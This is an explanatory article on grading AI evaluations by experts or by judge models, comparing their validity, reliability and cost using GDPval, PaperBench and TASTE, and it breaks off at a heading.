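# Expert grading and language-model grading of AI evaluations: cost, validity and the risk of a misdirected judge

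## The parts of an evaluation and who can supply them

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which evaluators give the system a set of tasks and score its outputs. A short program can do the scoring when each task has one right answer, as in multiple choice or arithmetic. But much of what people ask of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) is open-ended, such as medical advice, a legal argument or a research plan. Nobody can list every acceptable answer to these requests beforehand, so a grader has to read and judge each output. The grader can be an expert, meaning a person with professional knowledge of the field, or a judge model, meaning a language model that grades another model's output. Judge models are much faster and cheaper than experts, but how far anyone should trust their grades depends on the task.

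*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of three commercial models that uses a physician-written case in which a patient first types only "chest hurt." In a second message, the patient adds that they are 25 and have had a stabbing pain on the left side when breathing since the morning. The case comes with a description of a safe reply, which would ask about shortness of breath, how suddenly the pain began, recent injury and the risk of blood clots. It would also recommend emergency care if certain danger signs were present and hold off from naming a diagnosis. The description also lists faults, such as reassuring the patient because 25 is young, or recommending the emergency department merely because breathing hurts. Thousands of different replies would pass, since a reply could start with breathlessness or recent travel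 and two passing replies could have almost no sentences in common.

A program that compares strings of text cannot grade such replies. Even checking a diagnosis, a much narrower job, is difficult with this method. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain, in which a model orders examinations and then lists its diagnoses in its own words. "STEMI" and "acute ST-elevation myocardial infarction" mean the same kind of heart attack but share no words, so a word count would show no match. Word counting can also lead to the worse error of giving a bad answer a high score. One list missed a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), and a physician gave it 1 out of 5, but it repeated the patient's other illnesses and contained three quarters of the words in the correct answer.

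That physician scored 400 such lists without seeing any automatic score. BLEU, a machine-translation measure that counts runs of up to four words shared with a reference text, correlated with the physician's scores at 0.11. On this scale, 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The best word-counting measure reached 0.53, and a judge model reached 0.74. These results come from one physician scoring one system's answers, and Wu and colleagues had adjusted the judge model's instructions using the same 400 scores. But an earlier version had already reached 0.77, so the adjustment cannot explain the judge model's lead.

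### Task, reference solution, rubric, grade

The judge model's score was only the last step in that test. An evaluation of this kind needs four things:

1. a task, which is what the system has to do and the material it gets to do it with;
2. a reference solution, usually an expert's own answer, against which a grader compares the output;
3. a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one or uses to give a score;
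4. a grade.

For the chest-pain test, the tasks came from the records of a Boston hospital, so doctors had in effect already written them. But the doctors wrote each patient's history after the event and often gave away the diagnosis, so Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite every history as it would have stood when the patient arrived. The model sometimes marked a history as cleared of all giveaways when a revealing sentence remained word for word, so the team added a rule-based check. The reference solution was the hospital's discharge diagnosis. The researchers wrote the rubric, a five-point scale, and revised it after comparing the judge model's scores with those of an emergency physician with 12 years of experience. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 then did the grading.

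Other teams have divided the work differently. Physicians wrote the criteria for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, including those for a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure and chest pain at night. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) used an automated method to write its criteria. One of its rubrics, for a 74-year-old with mild heart trouble who wanted to know how many years they had left, gave credit for declining to predict a number without enough information.

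A model can also supply the reference solution. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and then graded with its own solution in view, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

Four parts with two possible suppliers each allow sixteen arrangements, not counting mixtures within a part. The parts also differ in how often they must be supplied. An expert writes a reference solution once but has to grade again for each new model. Wu and colleagues needed 400 reference diagnoses for their reported results but 15,600 grades, because they made 39 runs over the same 400 cases. Every further run adds 400 grades.

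### Target, proxy, reliability, validity

Whoever supplies the parts, an evaluation measures its target only indirectly. The target is the quality that the evaluators care about, which for the patient with chest pain might be whether the advice leads to the right care in time. A transcript can't show that, so evaluators use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the target. Here the proxy is a score of 4 or 5 for the final list of diagnoses. It can misrepresent the target even if the grader makes no mistakes, because the discharge diagnosis may be wrong or may rest on findings that came in after the patient had left the emergency department.

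*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses two social science terms for what can go wrong when measuring. Reliability is whether repeated grading, or grading by different graders, gives the same result. A grader who gives the same reply a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Friday has poor reliability. Validity is whether the grade measures the target. If the target is safety, a grader who gives longer replies higher grades has poor validity, even if the grades are consistent.

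Averaging over more grades reduces random error, the source of poor reliability, but not systematic error, the source of poor validity. The first version of the judge model in the chest-pain test scored answers 0.32 points below the physician on average. Suppose each of its grades also had an independent random error of about one point. The random error in the average would be about 1/√400, or 0.05 points, over 400 answers and 0.005 points over 40,000, but the 0.32-point gap would not shrink.

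A grader that gave full marks to any reply recommending the emergency department and zero to every other reply would be perfectly consistent, producing the same marks in a hundred repetitions. But it would reward the blanket referral that Hua and colleagues list as a fault, and fail a careful reply that asks the right questions first. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a thermometer stuck at one temperature, whose readings are always consistent.

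Real judge models have come close to this. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test meant to count the falsehoods that AI agents asserted while working in teams. The judge model counted every statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judge models made the same error under the same scoring. The fault lay in the question the judge had to answer, so a better judge would not have helped.

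Agreement among judge models is weak evidence that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three judge models and three senior law students rate a model's legal reasoning on 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The judge models agreed with one another far more than the students did on how thorough each step was (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each judge model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

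The paper concludes that the judge models are reliable but not valid. That may be right, but the students gave mostly 4s and 5s, and the average of three raters who barely agree beyond chance is a poor standard for judging any grader. On the simpler question of whether a step appeared at all, the judge models matched the students 96 to 98% of the time. But nearly every step did appear, so a grader that always answered yes would have done about as well.

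### Pointwise and pairwise grading

In pointwise grading, the grader scores each output separately, as in the chest-pain test. In pairwise grading, the grader sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Zheng and colleagues note that pointwise scores can miss small differences between two good answers and may shift if the judge model changes. Pairwise grading handles both problems better, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 15 pairs for 6 systems to 190 for 20. Pairwise results are also purely relative, so one reply wins even if both tell a patient with a clot in the lung to rest and see how it goes.

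### From word overlap to judge models

Before judge models, researchers who wanted automatic grades for free text mostly counted the words an output shared with a reference answer. BLEU was developed for translation and ROUGE for summarisation, where good outputs do tend to share words with a good reference. In conversation, two good replies can use quite different words. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down in favour of something active, while a chatbot's reply welcomes it and mentions a film about Turing. Both are sensible, but the chatbot's reply gets a BLEU score of 0. On Twitter conversations, BLEU's rankings correlated with people's at 0.34 and ROUGE's at 0.12. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, neither measure had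 a statistically significant correlation with human ratings. Two groups of human raters correlated with each other at about 0.95.

Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023 to use a strong language model as the judge instead, and tested how often it agreed with people. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with one follow-up each, ten for each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people judged which of two answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while two people agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%.

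The graders were mostly graduate students, whom the paper calls expert-level because they were more skilled than the average crowd worker. They earned $20 for judging 20 questions. A typical question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The graders had to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and more in a single verdict. The paper acknowledges that it largely neglects safety.

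The set-up also made agreement fairly easy to reach, because the six models ranged widely in ability, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a raw model with no assistant training. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were close and nearly 100% of the time when one was far ahead. Specialist evaluations often have to separate systems that are close. It is also somewhat unclear what the votes measured, since Chen and colleagues could reproduce 67% of them from surface features alone.

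The 2023 result was good evidence for everyday preferences. A cardiologist reading advice on chest pain does a different job, which includes noticing errors that a graduate student in another field would not think to suspect. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgments of 11 models with human annotations on 20 datasets. Where people had given graded scores, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Agreement beyond chance for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was 0.84 on one set of instruction-following tasks and 0.01 on medical safety.

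The medical figure deserves somewhat less weight because many models explained themselves on those items instead of giving a verdict, and the study replaced unusable responses with random ones, which pulls agreement towards zero. The models are also old by now. The figure still supports the narrower point that a judge model's record on general questions can't be relied on for specialist ones without a fresh check.

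### Two errors to weigh

Anyone choosing a grader risks paying for expertise that adds nothing or trusting a cheap score that measures something else, and a single evaluation can carry both risks. The physician scored 400 chest-pain cases, 139 of which involved a condition that can kill quickly if a doctor misses it. The AI system dangerously missed 41 of these 139 cases by the physician's scores, 39 by the first judge model's, and 38 by the revised judge model's. For an evaluator who wanted only the rate of dangerous misses, using the physician's scores instead of a judge model's changed the count by two or three cases.

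The share of all 400 answers counted as correct did depend on the grader. It was 58.5% by the physician's scores and 46.0% by the first judge model's. An evaluator who used only the judge model to save the physician's fee would have published a figure 12.5 percentage points lower, and nothing in the judge model's output would have revealed the problem. The physician's 400 grades were needed to find out that the judge model was adequate for one of the two numbers but not the other.

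## What expert-written evaluations involve and what they cost

The physician in the chest-pain test graded 400 short lists of diagnoses. Most professional work takes longer to produce and judge, and OpenAI has published fairly detailed figures on how much longer. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors, turned their own past work into 1,320 test tasks. Most of the published figures concern the 220 tasks, five per occupation, that OpenAI released publicly.

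### Recruiting experts and writing tasks

OpenAI advertised on sites such as LinkedIn and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Applicants needed at least four years of experience in their occupation, and those accepted had an average of 14. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Each writer then completed a practice task and revised it until an experienced reviewer approved it. OpenAI paid people for their training time, well before they had produced a usable task.

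Each task consists of a request and a deliverable. In one request, from a 2026 poster about *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must make a PDF that explains to staff, with screenshots, how to handle a certain kind of reservation. The expert attaches the files a colleague would have had, in this case a list of steps and a set of screenshots, and supplies a finished PDF as the reference solution. The experts estimated that the 220 tasks took an average of 9.49 hours each, and reviewers checked these estimates. Half the tasks took five hours or less, and the longest took 100 hours.

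Models beat the experts most often on tasks of under two hours and did steadily worse as tasks got longer. Dropping the long tasks would have saved money, but it would also have made the models look better than they were.

OpenAI's models first screened every task and flagged problems such as missing files or a job that looked too simple, though writers could ignore these flags. A generalist then checked that the task followed the project's rules, and someone in the writer's occupation checked that a colleague could do it with the material provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task met the standard. Each task got at least three human reviews and five on average, so the full set of 1,320 tasks took about 6,600.

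### Blind grading by experts

Graders came from the same occupation as the task. They saw the request, its files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranked the deliverables by how well each did the job, and explained the ranking in writing. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's outputs often contained em dashes, Claude's tended to use the first person, and Grok's occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

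Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the human deliverable. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 across the 220 tasks, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time, roughly a working year for one person. The study tested seven models. The true number of hours per model may be somewhat lower, because an expert who ranks several deliverables in one sitting reads the request and files only once. It may also be higher, because experts grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes.

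The best model was Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as the expert's or better. A rate like this doesn't show how bad the losing deliverables were, so OpenAI needed another round of expert grading for GPT-5's losses. The graders called about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of ratings, they thought GPT-5's deliverable was actually better than the expert's.

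### The expert bill

Patwardhan and colleagues value each task by multiplying the hours it took by the median hourly US wage for the occupation. The average task took 9.49 hours and is valued at $398.46, or about $42 an hour. If each comparison takes one hour, the 1,980 comparisons needed to grade a single model cost roughly $83,000 (1,980 × $42). Writing the 220 solutions is a one-time cost of about $88,000 (220 × $398.46).

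These sums use official wage figures, not what OpenAI paid the experts. The paper notes that these wages probably understate the market rate for such experienced people. Its averages are also slightly inconsistent. In a separate cost analysis of the same 220 tasks, the average is 404 minutes and $361, or $54 an hour. The same analysis puts the cost of a first-time grading session of 109 minutes at $86. At $86 per comparison, grading one model would cost about $170,000, so $83,000 is best read as the low end.

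Evidence on actual pay is thin. The 2026 conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues gives a minimum of $40 an hour, with higher rates depending on occupation, region and experience. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of labelling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour. At those rates, 1,980 hours would cost $79,200 and $990,000 respectively. Because the first rate is a minimum and the second a maximum, neither shows what a typical specialist charges. They do show that an evaluator can't apply one field's budget to another.

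These sums exclude recruitment, training and review. If each review took an hour, five reviews for each of the 220 tasks would add 1,100 hours, or about $46,000 at $42 an hour.

GPT-5 produced a deliverable for about 76 cents, or 1/474 of the expert's $361. Its 660 deliverables therefore cost around $500, while grading them took more than $80,000 of expert time at official wages.

### GDPval's judge model

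OpenAI also built a judge model from GPT-5. It receives the request, the files, two deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better deliverable. The expert graders worked without this kind of rubric, so OpenAI needed a new one for every task. Experts trained in rubric writing drafted the rubrics, and someone from the task's occupation reviewed them. A language model then suggested refinements, and an expert checked each one.

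To compare the judge model with the experts, the team converted each verdict to a number: 1 if the grader preferred the AI's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If H is an expert's verdict and A is the judge model's verdict on the same output, then

agreement = the average of 1 − |H − A|.

The team scored agreement between the judge model and an expert as 1 if their verdicts were identical, 0.5 if one chose a tie and the other a win or a loss, and 0 if their verdicts were opposite. It averaged these scores over the verdicts on each output, then over all of a model's outputs. It used the same formula to compare experts with each other. Average agreement was 65.7% between the judge model and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

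The five-point gap understates the difference between the judge model and the experts, because much of the agreement would occur by chance. Two graders who tossed coins would score 50%, and two who chose at random among win, tie and loss would score 56%. The judge model scores 15.7 points above 50% and the experts score 20.8 points above it, so the judge model achieves about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. Measured from 56%, it achieves about two thirds. Patwardhan and colleagues say that standard corrections for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, apply less directly here because the verdicts are ordered. This is a weak reason to leave them out, since weighted versions of kappa exist for ordered scores.

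Chance also helps explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. Experts preferred GPT-4o's deliverable to the human's only 12.5% of the time. A grader that always chose the human's deliverable, without reading anything, would agree with the experts on 87.5% of GPT-4o's outputs, or fewer if there were ties.

The judge model agreed with the experts less often on outputs from OpenAI's strong models. Strong models are harder for anyone to grade, but difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation, because the judge came closest to matching the experts' agreement with each other on other companies' models. The paper points to self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour outputs from itself or related models. This would be a problem if OpenAI used the judge to compare its models with its competitors'.

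The team also left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge model could not grade them reliably. It had no internet access, could run only one programming language, lacked some fonts and had trouble with audio. Each occupation has five tasks, and three of the 12 excluded were in software development, so the judge model could grade only two of the tasks for that occupation. OpenAI recommends expert comparison as the main method and does not consider the judge model "a full substitute" for it.

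### The judge model's bill

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose a comparison takes 60,000 input tokens for the request, files, rubric and two deliverables, and 4,000 output tokens for the reasoning and verdict. In autumn 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in that series. Each comparison would cost 60 cents for input and 20 cents for output, so 1,980 comparisons would cost $1,584. The same job would cost $317 with GPT-6 Sol and $16 with GPT-6 Luna.

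The token counts are guesses, and long spreadsheets or scanned pages could raise them. But even ten times as many tokens, charged at Astra's higher rates for long inputs, would cost about $30,000, a little over a third of the experts' $83,000. Evaluators who can wait may pay less, since OpenAI's *Flagship models* price page lists several newer models at 30% off the standard rate for results within two hours and 40% off for results within eight.

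Prices also change quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Such a cut would barely affect the choice between experts and a judge model, because the judge model's grading already costs only about 2% as much as the experts'. A judge model is expensive because of the expert work needed to set it up and check it.

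### How many models before a judge pays for itself

Some of that expert work is necessary whether experts or a language model does the grading. The table below assumes $42 an hour for expert time and uses three further guesses: each review takes an hour, each rubric takes four expert hours to write and check, and validation takes 1,320 hours. For validation, two experts each compare the same 660 pairs of deliverables, which shows how often they agree with each other and with the judge model.

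| Cost | Expert grading | Judge model | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | $88,000 | $88,000 | Once |
| Task reviews | $46,000 | $46,000 | Once |
| Rubrics | None | $37,000 | Once |
| Validation | None | $55,000 | Once per judge model |
| Grading | $83,000 | $1,600 | Every model tested |

The first two rows are the same for both methods, so they drop out of the comparison. Let R be the cost of the rubrics, V the cost of validation, E the cost of expert grading per model and J the cost of judge grading per model. With N models to test, the judge model is cheaper if R + V + N × J is less than N × E, which rearranges to

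N > (R + V) / (E − J).

With the figures above, the judge model costs less than expert grading when N exceeds 92,400 / 81,576, or about 1.13, so it is cheaper once a second model is tested. For the seven models in the study, expert grading would cost about $582,000 and the judge model about $103,000, including its rubrics and validation.

The experts' hourly rate barely affects N, because R, V and E are all costs of expert time and doubling the rate doubles all three. Hiring an oncologist at $500 an hour makes the saving much larger, but the judge model still has to grade two models before it pays for itself.

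Whether a judge model saves money depends on how much expert grading the evaluators would otherwise have bought. Nine comparisons per task is a generous design. With one per task, expert grading would cost $9,240 per model, and the judge model would need eleven models to pay for itself. The smaller design is less precise. If all comparisons were independent, the standard error of a win rate near 50% would be about 3.4 percentage points with 220 comparisons and 1.1 with 1,980. The real difference is smaller because comparisons on the same task are all affected by that task's peculiarities. A small team that wants to know whether one model is clearly better than another may do well to pay for 220 expert comparisons and skip the judge model.

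The formula also assumes that the judge model passes its validation. If it fails, the evaluators have spent R + V and still need experts for every model. If p is the probability that it passes, the expected saving per model falls to p × (E − J), and the break-even point becomes (R + V) / (p × (E − J)). When p is 0.5, the break-even point is three models with the large design and 21 with the small one.

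Validation is the largest cost of using a judge model. Unell and colleagues propose reducing it by choosing which outputs the experts label instead of picking them at random. Several other language models first grade every output, which is cheap. The method then draws a number of random subsets and keeps the one on which the judge model's agreement with those other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Experts label only that subset. In tests across 15 datasets, the method needed 32.5% fewer expert labels than random selection for an equally accurate estimate, and it saved $1,041.67 in one medical case. The saving depends on how well the other models indicate where the judge model and the experts differ. If all the models miss the same kind of mistake, the chosen subset may not reveal it.

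### When the judge model changes

The table lists validation as a cost per judge model because the evidence for one judge model doesn't carry over to its successor, and successors arrive often. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which judge models compare the outputs of AI systems with each other instead of with an expert's work. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an earlier edition that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge. By November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company had moved to a panel of three newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Only one of the three grades each comparison, so the panel needs no more gradings than a single judge would, but evaluators now have to validate three judge models.

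If evaluators pay for a full validation each time they replace the judge model, each judge must grade V / (E − J) models to recover that cost. With the large design this is less than one, so evaluators can change judges often and still save money. With one expert comparison per task it is 6.1, so replacing the judge after every five models would cost more than using the experts.

Changing the judge can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores from two versions of its legal test, because the revision changed the tasks and scoring as well as introducing a three-judge panel. Regrading earlier models costs little if the evaluators kept the models' outputs, at about $1,600 per model in the example above. For HealthBench, a medical test, Artificial Analysis instead keeps GPT-4.1 as the judge, although more capable models are now available.

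Evaluators can avoid much of the cost by reusing their expert labels. A new judge model can grade the same 660 pairs for about $530, and the evaluators can compare its verdicts with the existing labels. This works less well as the systems under test improve, because old labels provide little evidence of whether a judge model can grade outputs that are better than any the experts saw. When OpenAI measured its judge model's agreement with experts, the best system matched or beat the human deliverable less than half the time. By the 2026 poster, the top system did so about 74% of the time.

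### PaperBench

In GDPval, the rubrics existed only for the judge model. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI project, needed rubrics whether people or a model did the grading. It tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without access to the original code. Each agent submitted a folder of code, which the evaluators ran on a fresh computer before grading.

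Each rubric is a tree. The top requirement is that the paper's main contributions have been reproduced, and this splits into smaller and smaller requirements until a grader can mark each one pass or fail. For example, one pass-or-fail requirement is that the code converts a reward signal into 32 bins in the way the paper describes. The score for each branch is a weighted average of the scores below it. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements in total, with 69 in the smallest rubric and 1,963 in the largest.

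Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's own authors then corrected it, often over several rounds. This took many tens of hours per paper. At 50 hours each and $100 an hour, the 20 rubrics would cost $100,000. The team also had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would take part, and it had trouble training other people to write rubrics to its standard. Language models at the time could not produce a reliable rubric from start to finish.

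Starace and colleagues estimate that expert grading costs $1,200 per attempt, based on 12 hours of work at a hypothetical $100 an hour. This is probably too low, because they say elsewhere that grading takes tens of hours, and 12 hours would leave less than two minutes for each criterion in a rubric of average length.

The judge model grades one criterion at a time. For each criterion, it reads the paper, the relevant part of the rubric and the most relevant files from the submission, so it reads the same paper hundreds of times. Grading one attempt takes about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, which cost $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge.

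To measure the judge model's accuracy, the team graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the model's verdicts with their own. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a grader passes most of the criteria that deserve to pass and few that don't. Random guessing scored 0.49.

| Judge model | Cost per attempt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 |
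| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. GPT-4o cost nearly twice as much as o3-mini and did worse, and o1 cost more than twelve times as much for a gain of 0.01. The team chose o3-mini, which still got about one criterion in six wrong, assuming the human grades were all correct. The paper treats them as correct and doesn't report how often two experts would agree, so readers can't tell how close o3-mini's 0.83 comes to what a second expert would achieve. Given the 70.8% agreement between experts in GDPval, they probably wouldn't agree on everything here, although narrow pass-or-fail questions should produce fewer disputes than a choice between two finished reports.

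The judge model saves more than it costs to validate, even if only one AI model is tested. In the main experiment, each AI model attempted all 20 papers three times. Grading those 60 attempts would cost $72,000 with experts and about $4,000 with o3-mini. Both methods need the rubrics, so R cancels out of the formula, and the only added cost of using the judge model is validation. Hand-grading one attempt for each of five papers would cost $6,000, less than a tenth of the roughly $68,000 saved.

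At autumn 2026 prices for short inputs, the same number of tokens would cost $6 with GPT-6 Luna, $120 with GPT-6 Sol and $600 with GPT-6 Astra. The F1 of 0.83 applies only to o3-mini, so each of these models would need to be tested before replacing it as the judge. OpenAI released the hand-graded attempts so that people could test new judge models, and anyone can do so for little more than the price of the tokens.

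Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version of the test, which grades only whether the submission appears to contain the right code, without running it. This cuts the grading cost from $66 to about $10 per attempt. However, o3-mini was weakest at judging whether code is correct, with an F1 of 0.72, and the cheaper version relies entirely on that judgment. It leaves out the check on whether the final results match the paper's, where o3-mini did best, with an F1 of 0.94.

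## Collecting expert judgements that others can reproduce

A judge model's score for agreement with an expert is hard to interpret without a second expert's grades, as with PaperBench. When experts often disagree with each other, a judge model cannot match them all, and a low score may come from their disagreement as much as from the model's mistakes.

A simple model shows how much disagreement weakens the check. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, each expert finds it with probability q, and the experts' errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

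A = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

A judge model that never errs would match an expert's label with probability q. The table gives q for three levels of agreement that are used again below. It also covers a judge model that is right 80% of the time, and the last column gives the number of labelled pairs needed to put that model's score two standard errors above guessing.

| Agreement between two experts | Score of a perfect judge | Score of a judge that is right 80% of the time | Pairs needed to tell the 80% judge from a guesser |
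|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 57% | 190 |
| 68% | 80% | 68% | 31 |
| 77% | 87% | 72% | 21 |

When experts agree with each other 53% of the time, a perfect judge model would match their labels only 12 percentage points more often than one that guesses, so a small validation set would provide almost no information about the judge model's accuracy.

### Why experts disagree

Experts can disagree because one of them was careless. A doctor grading advice on chest pain may miss the line telling the patient to call an ambulance, and a second reading fixes that. If the rubric asks for "appropriate urgency" without defining it, two careful doctors can apply different standards until someone rewrites the rubric. A cardiologist and a family doctor will also notice different omissions, so evaluators can send each case to the expert who knows it best.

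None of these remedies helps when a question has more than one defensible answer, and more expert time won't produce a single correct label. Two good doctors who have read everything may still differ on whether a 25-year-old with mild symptoms should go to hospital tonight. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several valid readings.

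### How TASTE collected its labels

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) faced all of these problems in *TASTE*, which tests whether language models can tell a strong AI safety research proposal from a weak one. There is no answer key for this, so the paper uses the preferences of experienced researchers.

The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. For each proposal, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. One question was what research would help a team whose defences against malicious instructions do well on tests but fail against new attacks in real use. The team added some questions of its own, kept 45 in total, and had Opus 4.6 write three short proposals for each, making 135.

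Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience graded the proposals, four to each question. They first worked alone and gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical language-model idea, a 3 something a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 the level of an experienced full-time researcher. They also reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. The instructions encouraged them to mark close calls as equal and told them to judge each idea on its own merits rather than on how well it answered the question.

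The four researchers then split into two pairs. Partners discussed their disagreements and revised their own scores, but they didn't have to reach a consensus. In one pair, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple first step that someone ought to take, while the partner disliked it for lacking novelty. Their rankings barely changed after they explained their reasons to each other.

People who have spent an hour persuading each other tend to agree more, whether or not they are right. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the two "held-out" researchers in the other pair, who took no part in the discussion.

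The schedule gave each researcher 90 minutes of solo scoring and 60 minutes of discussion for every five questions. The 45 questions make nine groups of five, with four researchers on each, so the total is 9 × 4 × 2.5 = 90 researcher hours, 54 for scoring and 36 for discussion. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the labels would cost $9,000, plus recruitment and training.

### What discussion and filtering each contributed

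Solo preferences agreed with those of held-out researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences held with strong confidence. The full results for proposals written for the same question support discussion less strongly than these two figures suggest.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
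| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Across all preferences, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before. Discussion seems to have helped only where researchers ended up strongly confident, and even there the evidence is weak. Agreement rose from 59% (about 70 comparisons) to 68% (about 60), a difference of roughly one standard error. Baig and colleagues also averaged the two partners' solo scores, which gave 57%, some evidence that the conversation added information beyond a second opinion. Perhaps it helped people recognise which of their opinions deserved confidence, more than it changed their minds.

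The recordings help explain why talking had limited effects. The team had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% the text confused both, in 5% they differed over how well a proposal answered its question, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Conversation can often settle these kinds of disagreement, but they made up only 37% of the total. Another 23% came from different expectations about how an experiment would turn out or how future AI would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. The remaining 19% had other causes. Baig and colleagues recommend giving future graders proposals closer to their specialisms, which should help most with gaps in knowledge and perhaps with some differing expectations.

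The last filter kept only pairs where the researcher's two overall scores differed by at least two points. This raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but cut the comparisons from 58 to 18. To get enough pairs, the team also paired proposals written for different questions, which was possible because everyone used the same 1-to-5 scale. That produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After limiting each proposal to ten appearances, the team had 92 pairs from 50 proposals, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

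### What the 77% covers

Those 92 pairs are the clear cases. Four researchers comparing three proposals on each of 45 questions could have produced 540 preferences between proposals for the same question, but only 19 passed the confidence and score filters. Agreement on the discarded preferences was mostly close to chance, so the 77% doesn't show how well experts or judge models handle a typical pair of proposals. This matters for anyone who wants a judge model to choose among a lab's real proposals, many of which will be close in quality.

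The human agreement figure is also simulated, because for most pairs drawn from different questions, no held-out researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal at random from the two held-out researchers who had graded it, and counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred. The two scores could come from different people, one of whom might be a harsher marker, so the team thinks the figure slightly understates agreement. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

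Other choices can lower the 77% agreement estimate. When the team varied which pairs it dropped to enforce the ten-appearance limit, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%. Removing every pair that contained one of the four most frequent proposals left 52 pairs and about 70% agreement. The team also tested its filters on the same judgements that produced the 77%, so a new group of researchers might agree less. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and four supplied none. A judge model on this test is therefore largely predicting two people's preferences, although their colleagues mostly share them on these pairs.

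One commenter on the results objected that people and models alike had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule gave people six minutes to score each proposal alone and four to discuss it, and the models had no web search. A side study by the team lends the objection some support. In it, researchers compared longer proposals by people with proposals by a model, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time, but the graders also agreed with each other only about half the time. Random votes would have given the same result, so it may not mean that the model writes proposals as well as people do. Baig and colleagues concluded that the graders would have needed more time and a discussion stage.

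### How judge models did

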